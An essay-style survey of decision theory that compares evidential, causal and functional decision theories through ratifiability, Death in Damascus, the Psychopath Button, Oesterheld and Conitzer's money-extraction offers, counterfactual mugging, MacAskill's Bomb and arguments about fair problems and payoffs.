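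Paying can't protect him. On his prior, the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and the paying policy costs an average of $1.09 over the two rounds. An evidentialist who assessed policies without updating would therefore keep the money, as she would with the letter. Under ordinary EDT he pays, because if he pays, the red light in front of him may be one that he rigged.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. The false warnings would make each warning less alarming, but you would have just as many migraines. Even under EDT, you wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance. But on receiving a warning, you would be glad to learn that you had bought them, and John gets the same kind of comfort from paying his dollar.

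The calculation depends on how John should update when he doesn't know which round he is in. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about his own position in time shouldn't affect his beliefs about what the world is like, so when he sees red he learns only that he sees red at least once. Rigging the lights can't change whether he ever sees red, since he can rig them only after seeing it. His probability of torture is therefore 0.495/0.59, about 84%, whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar.

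Most philosophers who work on the topic reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also modify the case so that it no longer matters. The captors toss a second fair coin to decide which round has a bright light and which a dim one. John can now never have the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, it is

```
0.4725 / 0.545  ≈  86.7%
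```

The major theories of how to update in such situations all give these figures. Since John pays at most twice, he should pay under EDT if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the second round with a twin who is sure to choose as John does, for readers who think that losing one's memory is a failure of rationality.

They also claim that the tickle defence clearly fails here, because what matters is John's choice, not any feeling that precedes it. That is right if he is certain he always chooses the same way, for the same reason that self-knowledge doesn't help against an infallible predictor. They say the case still works if he is less than certain. But he might then know his inclinations well enough to estimate what he did in an earlier round, and paying now would tell him less about that earlier choice.

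Ratification is a more serious difficulty. Isaacs and Levinstein grant in a note that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, and Jeffrey's test shows why. Suppose John has decided to pay on seeing red. He is then confident that he decided the same way in any earlier round. If his hand slipped and he kept the dollar, the slip would be no evidence about that round, so his probability of torture would stay at 86.7% and he would be $1 better off. Paying is therefore not ratifiable. If he has decided not to pay, his probability of torture is 90% whether or not he slips, so keeping the dollar is ratifiable.

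The infallible predictor in XOR blackmail can foresee a slip, but John's case has no predictor. This makes his case more natural but also more exposed to Jeffrey's test. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that their target is EDT without a ratifiability requirement. They are sceptical of ratifiability anyway, mainly because it rules out every option in some problems.

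## Ratification in causal decision theory

In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, a causal decision theorist can choose without predicting her own choice, because one act is better in every case. But CDT's formula weights each fact K by its probability. If a predictor has settled K by forecasting her choice, that probability depends on how likely she thinks she is to choose each act. When no act is best in every case, her expectations about herself can determine which act looks best, and those expectations change once she starts to favour that act.

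### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the standard example in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces the story behind it to the ninth century or earlier. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

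Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which he compiles weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book lists the correct city for them. Nobody can change the book now, but going to Aleppo is strong evidence that it lists Aleppo, and staying in Damascus is strong evidence that it lists Damascus.

Suppose a woman in this position values her survival at $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death's predictions are never wrong. Let d be her probability that the book says Damascus. Under CDT, her options are worth

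```
U(stay) = (1 − d) · $1,000,000
U(flee) = d · $1,000,000 − $1,000
```

Fleeing is better than staying when d is above 0.5005, and worse when d is below it. To test whether an option is ratifiable, she supposes she will take it and compares both acts using the probabilities she would then have, as in Skyrms's causal definition.

| She supposes that she will | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Ratifiable? |
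|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $999,000 | No |
| Flee | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | No |

Neither option is ratifiable, and Death doesn't have to be infallible for this to be true. If he is right 99% of the time, a woman who expects to stay values staying at $10,000 and fleeing at $989,000. Staying becomes ratifiable only if his accuracy falls to 50.05% or below.

An evidentialist who has adopted Jeffrey's test can drop it when it rules out every option, since plain EDT still gives her an answer. The problem is harder for a causal theorist to avoid because it comes from CDT's own formula, which requires a value for d.

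### Deliberating until the options tie

Skyrms's model of deliberation is one way to find that value. Suppose she starts 90% sure she will stay. Fleeing looks much better, so she becomes more confident that she will flee. Her greater confidence is evidence that the appointment is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive, and she calculates again.

| Her probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
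|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $899,000 |
| 70% | $300,000 | $699,000 |
| 50.05% | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 30% | $700,000 | $299,000 |

She lowers her probability of staying when it is above 50.05% and raises it when it is below. At 50.05%, staying and fleeing have equal expected utility, so her calculations give her no reason to change her beliefs, and she is in a deliberational equilibrium. If fleeing cost $500,000 instead of $1,000, the two would be equal at 75%.

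Her rule for revising beliefs only has to "seek the good", in Skyrms's phrase, which roughly means that she must raise her probability of an act only if the act looks better than what she currently expects overall. At 90% she expects 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $899,000 = $179,900, so she raises her probability of fleeing. She must also avoid jumping straight to certainty, or she would swing between the two cities forever. Armendt notes that continuous revision always reaches equilibrium in this problem, and that revision in separate steps does so if the steps shrink suitably.

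Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that she should continue until the options tie because an agent should use all the relevant information freely available to her before she decides. The result of her own calculation is such information, since it tells her something about where Death will be. Arntzenius appeals to his principle against foreseeable regret, since a woman who becomes sure that she will flee already wishes she were staying. He therefore requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium when she decides, and uses the step-by-step process only to show that an equilibrium exists.

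Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither requirement. He applies the theory at every moment of deliberation, so the rational act is whichever looks best by the agent's beliefs when she stops. If she has to leave for Aleppo now or never, and is 70% sure that she will stay, she should flee. He agrees that someone with unlimited time would reach the tie, but argues that thinking takes time she could spend on other things. This seems sensible for people with limited time. It also means that two agents with the same evidence and aims can have opposite obligations because one of them was interrupted sooner.

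A computer program that learns by trial and error can face a similar instability. In reinforcement learning, a "value-based" learner estimates the reward from each action and uses these estimates to choose. Bell and co-authors studied such learners in 2021, in environments where the rewards can depend directly on the learner's policy. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they proved that these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to the best policy. Newcomb's problem suggests why, if the predictor responds to the learner's general policy and ignores its occasional experiments. A learner that had nearly settled on one-boxing would get $1,000 more each time it experimented with taking both boxes. Its estimates would then push it away from one-boxing, even though that policy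 earns the most.

### What to do at the tie

At equilibrium both cities are worth $499,500, so CDT gives the woman no reason to prefer either. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Joyce lets her choose whichever she likes, while Arntzenius treats the theory as governing only what she should believe about her choice. Armendt simplifies the advice to "just pick", a rule of thumb that spares her from working out the equilibrium in complicated problems. Levinstein and Soares themselves assume she tosses a mental coin that gives her a 50.05% chance of staying. They argue that if she stayed 90% of the time in such situations, it would be irrational for her to believe she was only 50.05% likely to stay.

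Death has foreseen how she breaks the tie, so she dies either way. Under EDT she stays, because her expected payoff is $0 given that she stays and −$1,000 given that she flees. She also stays under FDT, because a different output from her decision procedure would change both her city and Death's appointment. A CDT agent who tosses the mental coin flees 49.95% of the time, wasting $499.50 on average.

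The causal theorist replies that whether the woman stays or flees, she would have survived if she had done the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls this cold comfort, since she knows in advance that she will die either way. The $499,500 valuation is also odd, because it includes worlds in which she and Death are in different cities, and she is certain that no such world is actual.

In some problems, she can't even settle at a tie. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the agent if she is left undecided. Settling on either city gives her a 40% chance of survival, which is better than remaining undecided. But neither city is ratifiable, because if she settles on one, the other offers a 60% chance. Schwarz wants decision theory to serve as instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should cover this case.

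### A coin that Death cannot foresee

In 2014, Arif Ahmed used the same instability to argue against CDT. Suppose fleeing is now free and a merchant offers the woman a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, she uses the toss to choose her city. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin, but he does no better than chance at predicting how it lands. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts her city perfectly.

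Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has a 50% chance of survival. Under EDT, buying the coin for $1 is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $499,999, while choosing a city herself is worth $0, so she would pay up to $500,000 for the coin. FDT gives the same result, because Death can copy her decision procedure but not the coin toss.

Under CDT she compares the options using a single probability d for Death's location:

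```
U(stay) = (1 − d) · $1,000,000
U(flee) = d · $1,000,000
U(coin) = $500,000 − $1
```

The values of the two cities add up to $1,000,000, so at least one is worth $500,000 or more, and at equilibrium she values each at exactly $500,000. She therefore never pays a dollar for the coin, whatever she believes about Death, even though it is her only real chance of escape.

The blog post *Dicing with death* replies that this objection ignores how a rational agent deliberates. An agent who becomes inclined to stay in Damascus should expect Death there, and will then think Aleppo better. She can't settle on either city, so she ends up exactly undecided between them and certain not to toss the coin.

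I think the value of this reply depends on how she resolves her indecision. If she does so in a way that Death can't foresee, she already has a 50% chance of survival, and it would be sensible to refuse to pay the merchant for the same chance. But Ahmed's case stipulates that Death foresees everything except the toss, so her own way of picking a city gives her no chance. The reply describes her state of mind correctly, but it doesn't justify refusing the coin.

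*Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so it gives a further case meant as a counterexample to every standard version. Carl can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. He values immortality at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he gets a conversation with the gods, which he values at $1,501.

| Carl goes to | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
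|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus is worse than both cities wherever Death is, so Carl won't go there under CDT, and no ratification procedure can change that. He dies in one of the cities with $0. Under EDT or FDT, he climbs Olympus, meets Death there and gets $500. This objection is less new than it seems, because two-boxers already refuse to choose an act that is worse in every case, even when the people who choose it end up with more. Ahmed's coin is harder to dismiss because no other option in Ahmed's case dominates it.

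### The Psychopath Button

In Death in Damascus, the two cities are almost equally good choices. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT also goes wrong when one option seems clearly right. In his example, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he would far rather live among them than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

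In Egan's Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press the button. At first, causal decision theory favors pressing, because Paul is probably not a psychopath and pressing won't make him one. Egan considers pressing irrational, since anyone who does it should expect to die.

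Egan's Murder Lesion has the same structure. In Joyce's numerical version, an assassin is aiming at a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits and −30 if she misses, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion, which 20% of people have, steadies people's nerves but makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit.

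If l is her probability of having the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 40 · l. The population figures give l = 20%, so shooting is worth 2. But someone who shoots has the lesion with probability 0.16/0.24, or two-thirds, and someone who doesn't has it with probability 0.04/0.76, or about 5%. Shooting is therefore worth −16.7 if she supposes that she will shoot, and 7.9 if she supposes that she won't. So neither option is ratifiable, and the two are worth the same when she is about 32% sure that she will shoot.

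Armendt defends CDT with what he calls the Simple Response. He argues that Egan takes a recommendation based on the assassin's initial beliefs and applies it after she has come to expect a miss, when CDT recommends holding fire. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. At the next step, she would infer from her decision to hold fire that she probably lacks the lesion and should shoot. Schwarz similarly denies that CDT tells the man to press the button. On his view, the man should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

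This corrects Egan's description of CDT, but it doesn't support his verdict that pressing is irrational. If a person at equilibrium may pick either option, the man may press the button. If the assassin tosses a mental coin instead, she shoots about one time in three, and two-thirds of those shots miss. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) raises a further difficulty for Arntzenius's mixed decisions, arguing that in many of these cases they rely on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

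A causal theorist can also deny that the intuition matters. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case already exists against CDT, and that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, they don't either. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion may partly explain people's reaction, since holding fire is safe and shooting is a gamble. A causal theorist could then build risk aversion into CDT, or explain the intuition away if she thinks risk aversion is irrational. With Joyce's numbers, however, a miss would have to count six times as heavily before holding fire became ratifiable. If it counted only twice as heavily, the assassin would still be about 15% likely to shoot at equilibrium.

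FDT's verdict depends on what psychopathy is. *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that being a psychopath consists partly in what you would do in various circumstances. The man's decision procedure then settles both whether he presses and whether he is a psychopath, so he doesn't press. On another reading, psychopathy, like the lesion, influences his actions but doesn't depend on his decision procedure. An FDT agent then holds it fixed, as a CDT agent would. If foreseeing her own choice changes her probability of being a psychopath, she faces the same instability and needs a ratification procedure.

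### Degrees of ratifiability

*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends CDT, observes that such cases have prompted a wide range of modifications and rejections of the theory. A mild modification requires ratifiability only when some option is ratifiable, and uses another rule when none is. If the other rule is EDT, the woman stays in Damascus and the assassin does not shoot. But under this modification, a ratifiable option takes priority over any unratifiable one, however poor the ratifiable option is.

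Another approach, which David James Barnett proposed in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), lets ratifiability come in degrees. A simple measure is how much an agent who had decided on an option would gain by switching to the best alternative.

| Problem | Option | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay | $999,000 |
| | Flee | $1,001,000 |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot | 16.7 |
| | Hold fire | 7.9 |
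| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | $1,000 |
| | Take both | −$1,000 |

If an agent chooses the option she would gain least by switching away from, she stays in Damascus, does not shoot, and still takes both boxes. Apart from one-boxers, most critics of equilibrium reasoning wanted these verdicts.

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, from 2013, reaches the same verdicts differently. In each state, it compares an option with a benchmark, such as the average value of all the options in that state. It then weights these differences by the probability of each state given the option. In the Murder Lesion, the averages are −15 with the lesion and 5 without it:

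```
Shoot:      2/3 · (−15)  +  1/3 · 5         ≈  −8.3
Hold fire:  1/19 · 15    +  18/19 · (−5)    ≈  −3.9
```

Averages are problematic because irrelevant options can change them. Suppose the assassin has a third option worth −50 if she has the lesion and 0 otherwise. She would never take it, since holding fire is always at least as good. But it changes the averages to −26.7 with the lesion and 3.3 without it, so shooting scores 0, holding fire scores −1.8, and she shoots. A benchmark theorist can exclude such options from the average, but then needs a principled way to decide which to exclude. Using the gain from switching instead avoids this particular problem, because nobody would switch to the extra option.

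In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT, that Ahmed's cases support EDT, and that neither theory handles both kinds of case. He proposes that an option's worth depends on how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes that option and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

### An offer that loses money

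*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death with a seller who profits from the buyer's instability. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and she can foresee any randomizing he does.

Whichever box he buys has a 0.25 probability of containing $3, so the expected value of buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under EDT and FDT, he doesn't buy a box.

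Under CDT he buys. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, and likewise for box 2:

```
Pr(box 1 full) = p0 + p2
Pr(box 2 full) = p0 + p1
Sum            = 1 + p0  ≥  1
```

At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, and buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid, he updates on his choice and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

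The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75% of the time. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, with ε above zero, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use a prize of $2.10. The buyer would think one of the boxes was worth at least $1.05, but the box he bought would be worth 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

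Ratification doesn't protect the buyer. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both look worth more than a dollar, so no option is ratifiable. Choosing the most nearly ratifiable option, the one with the least to gain from switching, helps only sometimes. If the seller's mistakes are evenly divided between the two wrong predictions, a buyer would expect to gain $1.875 by switching and a decliner $1.625, so he declines. If she never mistakes a buyer for a decliner, the buyer's expected gain drops to $1.50, so he buys.

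If the buyer had an unpredictable coin, choosing a box at random would be ratifiable and would earn an expected 50 cents. But the seller may be able to predict that he will use a coin even if she can't predict how it lands. If she then leaves both boxes empty, there is again no ratifiable option. In another version, she watches him and empties the boxes if he starts tossing the coin. Tossing it would then cause his loss, so under CDT he buys a box without tossing.

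Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a more promising repair, in which the buyer considers one set of probabilities on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every set. By the same rule, the woman in Damascus would buy Ahmed's coin, which is worth $499,999 wherever Death is. However, the buyer turns down both boxes even though at least one of them must be full, and some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of two such complementary bets. The repair also requires an account of which sets of probabilities he should consider.

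### Paying to avoid the offer

A second version of the scheme makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to see the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to show him the boxes if he pays her 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether he will accept, and he can't commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

He could refuse on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday and lose nothing. But if he follows CDT, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it. Paying 20 cents is better, so he pays.

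Unlike a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, the buyer still wants to be bound after the prediction has been made. He would pay up to 25 cents to be bound to buy nothing, if that were the only binding available. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast, so it counts as evidence about the boxes, but on Tuesday he treats it as his own act and ignores that evidence.

For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer think the inconsistency is worse than earlier ones. A CDT agent who changes her mind in Newcomb's problem can explain that she has lost influence over box B, and an EDT agent who changes her mind about see-through boxes can explain that she has seen inside. Between Monday and Tuesday, the agent neither loses influence nor sees anything that could explain the change in this way.

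Precommitment would save the buyer from the certain loss but might not keep him from buying. Suppose that on Monday he could bind himself to any of the three acts, after the seller had predicted which one he would choose, as accurately as before. If he followed CDT, he would judge that at least one box is as likely as not to be full and bind himself to buying it, with the same expected loss of 25 cents.

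Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar result for a theory they call policy-CDT, under which the buyer's choice on Tuesday follows the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He no longer pays the 20 cents, because buying nothing on Tuesday is a better policy than paying on Monday. He still loses money in the original offer, where he makes only one decision.

Policy-CDT also needs a rule for when a problem starts. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's two boxes on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday would have influenced the scan. If she has no peppermint decision to make, her first decision comes on Saturday and she takes both boxes. A causal theorist would hardly accept that the peppermint decision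 should affect her choice on Saturday. One could avoid this by always starting from the beginning of the agent's life, as Meacham's cohesive rule does, but then she must give up two-boxing whenever the predictor studied her after she was born.

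## What acting as though bound costs, and whether payoffs settle the dispute

An agent who acts as though she had bound herself sometimes loses by doing so. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller who pays the driver loses $1,000, but she has already had her ride. In other cases, the agent knows before she chooses that following the best policy will hurt her, and she has received nothing in return. Defenders of functional and updateless decision theory mostly accept these losses because they think agents who choose this way do better overall.

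### A toss already lost

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines that Omega, a perfect predictor, has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. She first heard of the game after the toss, so she could not bind herself beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov asks readers to disregard any parallel worlds in which the coin landed heads.

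```
Before the toss:   V(policy of paying)   = 0.5 · $10,000 − 0.5 · $100 = $4,950
                   V(policy of refusing) = $0

After tails:       V(pay)    = −$100
                   V(refuse) = $0
```

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying. FDT's formula also recommends paying, because the agent doesn't condition on the tails, and her output for "asked after tails" determines what Omega predicts on heads. The entry also says Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay if they imagine that Omega regularly makes such offers. But repeated offers change the problem, because a CDT agent also has a reason to pay if paying today makes a reward more likely next time.

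The traveller passes Gauthier's test for an assurance, because she would probably be dead if she had not given one. Someone who pays Omega would fail a similar test, because she is $100 worse off than if she had never been disposed to pay. So a person who thinks the traveller should pay because she got what she bargained for can consistently refuse to pay Omega.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argues that if you want to be someone who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. This is the argument from precommitment again, and another commenter gives the usual reply, that you can precommit only before the toss, when the calculation is different. A third, who works on AI, says that any agent who refuses would rewrite itself to pay, so a theory that recommends refusing is unstable. That is right about future tosses, but once this coin has landed tails, a system that follows CDT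 or EDT gains nothing by rewriting itself to pay on this toss.

The same discussion introduces No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. One reply is that the agent has met Omega, so she can be certain it exists, whereas No-mega almost certainly doesn't. But this reply requires her to update on meeting Omega, and if she also updated on the coin landing tails, she would keep her money. Before she has met either of them, a policy of paying gains her $4,950 on average if she will meet Omega and forgoes $10,000 if she will meet No-mega. She should adopt it only if she is at least 2.02 times as likely to meet Omega as No-mega, and it is unclear what would justify that ratio.

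*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5s in the calculation come from. A commenter on Nesov's post found a similar difficulty with the rule that you should do whatever your past self, given perfect knowledge, would have precommitted to. That past self would have known that the coin would land tails and precommitted to refusing. So an agent who pays must set aside the toss result but keep what she has learned about Omega's rules, and she needs a reason for treating the two differently.

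One variation removes the need to average over heads and tails. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, and someone who never pays gets nothing. The commenter who describes this version thinks it shows why we should care about the original. But an ordinary evidentialist also pays here if she regards paying on heads as good evidence that she would have paid on tails. She can update on the toss and still collect $9,900, so the variation gives her no reason to ignore it.

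### Ruin for a dollar

Schwarz describes a case in which a blackmailer will reveal something that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Unlike the homeowner's payment in the termite case, this payment prevents the damage, so you pay under both CDT and EDT. Under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

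Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result in a case of their own. A blackmailer has started a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless she pays $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even though she is holding the letter and knows that the prediction about her was wrong. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

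The same arithmetic limits Schwarz's example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. An FDT agent, too, would pay a blackmailer with any ordinary error rate.

### The bomb

In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill removed this limit with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take Left. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

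Under CDT and EDT you take Right and pay the $100, since you can see the bomb. Under FDT you take Left. If your life is worth L dollars, a policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb has an expected cost of L/10²⁴ dollars, because the predictor almost never leaves a bomb for someone with that policy. A policy of taking Right costs about $100 in expectation. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless your life is worth more than $10²⁶.

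Defenders of FDT reply that people with this policy almost never see a bomb. If ten billion of them faced such a predictor, the chance that any would burn would be about one in a hundred trillion, and the rest would each save $100. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues more generally that when predictors are fallible, the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are less likely than those in which it does better.

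A defender can add that people accept much larger risks of death to save smaller sums, for instance by driving across town to a cheaper shop. But a driver doesn't know that this trip will kill her. A driver who knew this would stay at home, and nobody would tell her to go on the grounds that driving to cheaper shops is a good policy.

People may resist taking Left partly because of doubts that the case rules out. Suppose you value your life at $1,000,000 and think there is more than one chance in 10,000 that someone would put a bomb in Left whatever your policy was. Taking Right is then the better policy even under FDT. It is hard to imagine being surer than that about a dead stranger's methods. But we are supposed to accept the predictor's record, and taking Left looks just as bad when we do. Bomb doesn't refute someone who already accepts FDT's way of choosing, but it shows that she has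 to accept a choice that looks this bad.

### The argument from payoffs

To justify these losses, defenders of FDT point to the gains that come with them. Their argument has two premises:

1. In fair problems, agents who follow FDT do at least as well as agents who follow CDT or EDT, and sometimes better.
2. If the followers of one theory do best in fair problems, that theory is correct.
3. So FDT is correct.

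Evidentialists have long used a simpler version of the argument from payoffs against causal theorists. Lewis summed it up in 1981 as "Why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box in Newcomb's problem mostly leave with a million dollars, so evidentialists challenge two-boxers to explain why they end up poorer if their choice is the rational one.

Some restriction to fair problems is necessary, because no rule does best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of taking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches exactly the people who follow it. Schwarz similarly argues that an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime should not build an FDT agent if somebody is waiting to give FDT agents bad options and CDT agents good ones. The commenter on his post replies that this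 is no objection to FDT, because no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. The alphabet case is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent decides.

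This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reply to Joyce, who says that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They accept that such a claim can explain why a rule we already know to be bad, like alphabetical decision theory, succeeds. But they argue that using it against a new theory that recommends one-boxing assumes what is in dispute. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. A causal theorist can accept that the predictor rewards an act and not a theory, and still hold that the act is irrational.

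It is also hard to say what counts as behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A traveller whom the driver abandons never reaches town, so her behaviour must include what she would have done there. In counterfactual mugging, Omega pays the agent after heads only if it predicts she would have handed over money after tails. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider it unfair to punish someone in one problem for her rational behaviour in a different one. A critic can say that Omega does this, because being asked for money after tails and being offered it after heads are different problems.

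Schwarz finds a further ambiguity in "depends". If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the act influences the outcome, a causal theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of box B, which the agent can't influence. He grants that there may be a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

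The definition also includes a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares want to exclude. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on the player's act, yet an FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. They suggest instead comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself. But they don't know how, in general, to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. Until someone does, the first premise relies on an intuitive sense of fairness that the two sides don't share.

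### Who is counted

Even if we agree on which problems are fair, the results depend on whose payoffs we average. In the table, the driver and the predictor who sends the termite letter are 99% accurate.

| Case | Among people who have made the observation | Among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | In town: refusers $0, payers −$1,000 | In the desert: refusers −$990,000, payers −$10,990 |
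| XOR blackmail | With a letter: refusers −$916,667, payers −$2,121 | All householders: refusers −$100,000, payers −$100,892 |
| Counterfactual mugging | After tails: refusers $0, payers −$100 | Before the toss: refusers $0, payers $4,950 |
| Bomb | Seeing the bomb: Right −$100, Left death | Before seeing it: Right about −$100, Left almost nothing |

The two columns favour opposite choices in every row. An agent following EDT uses the first column because she takes into account everything she knows, including that she is in town or has received a letter. Agents following FDT or UDT use the second because they assess a choice from the standpoint they had before the observation.

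CDT relies on a finer comparison than either column gives. A causal theorist compares people who share every fact that their choice can't influence, whether or not they know those facts. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe her answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", causalists do better among people who walk into a room containing only $1,000, and also among people who walk into a room containing $1,001,000. She considers it irrelevant that evidentialists tend to walk into better rooms. In XOR blackmail she separates the recipients who have termites from those who don't, and refusers are $1,000 better off in each group. If the predictor is infallible, no payer with termites ever gets a letter, so in the termite group she must compare an actual refuser with a hypothetical payer.

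EDT prefers specific groups, with good reason. An insurer who knows that a driver is nineteen shouldn't use the accident rate for all ages. But a correlation within a group can be misleading if the way people got into the group created it, as with the homeowners who receive letters. This explains why the first column is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to pay after receiving the letter, but not why the traveller should pay the driver. Looking only at travellers in town leaves out those who died, but it correctly shows that paying once in town costs $1,000.

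FDT's defenders can't just compare outcomes across the whole population, either. In the smoking lesion, smokers die of cancer more often than non-smokers, yet FDT recommends smoking. Its defenders have to say that they are asking how people would do if they followed a given theory, and that how those who happen to smoke fare doesn't answer this.

Isaacs and Levinstein use the same sort of comparison against EDT in their Torture case. Captives who pay to rig the warning light do better only if we count red lights instead of people.

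Causal theorists can also construct cases in which CDT's followers end up richer. Isaacs and Levinstein describe one from Arntzenius, in which a predictor forecasts whether an agent will win or lose her bets. EDT's followers tend to lose money in the long run. In another case, from Ian Wells, a follower of EDT is certain to end up poorer than a follower of CDT. But Isaacs and Levinstein deny that the two agents in Wells's case face the same decision problem, because they have different expectations about their own choices. Comparing payoffs therefore also requires a view on which differences between agents are part of the problem and which are due to the theories they follow.

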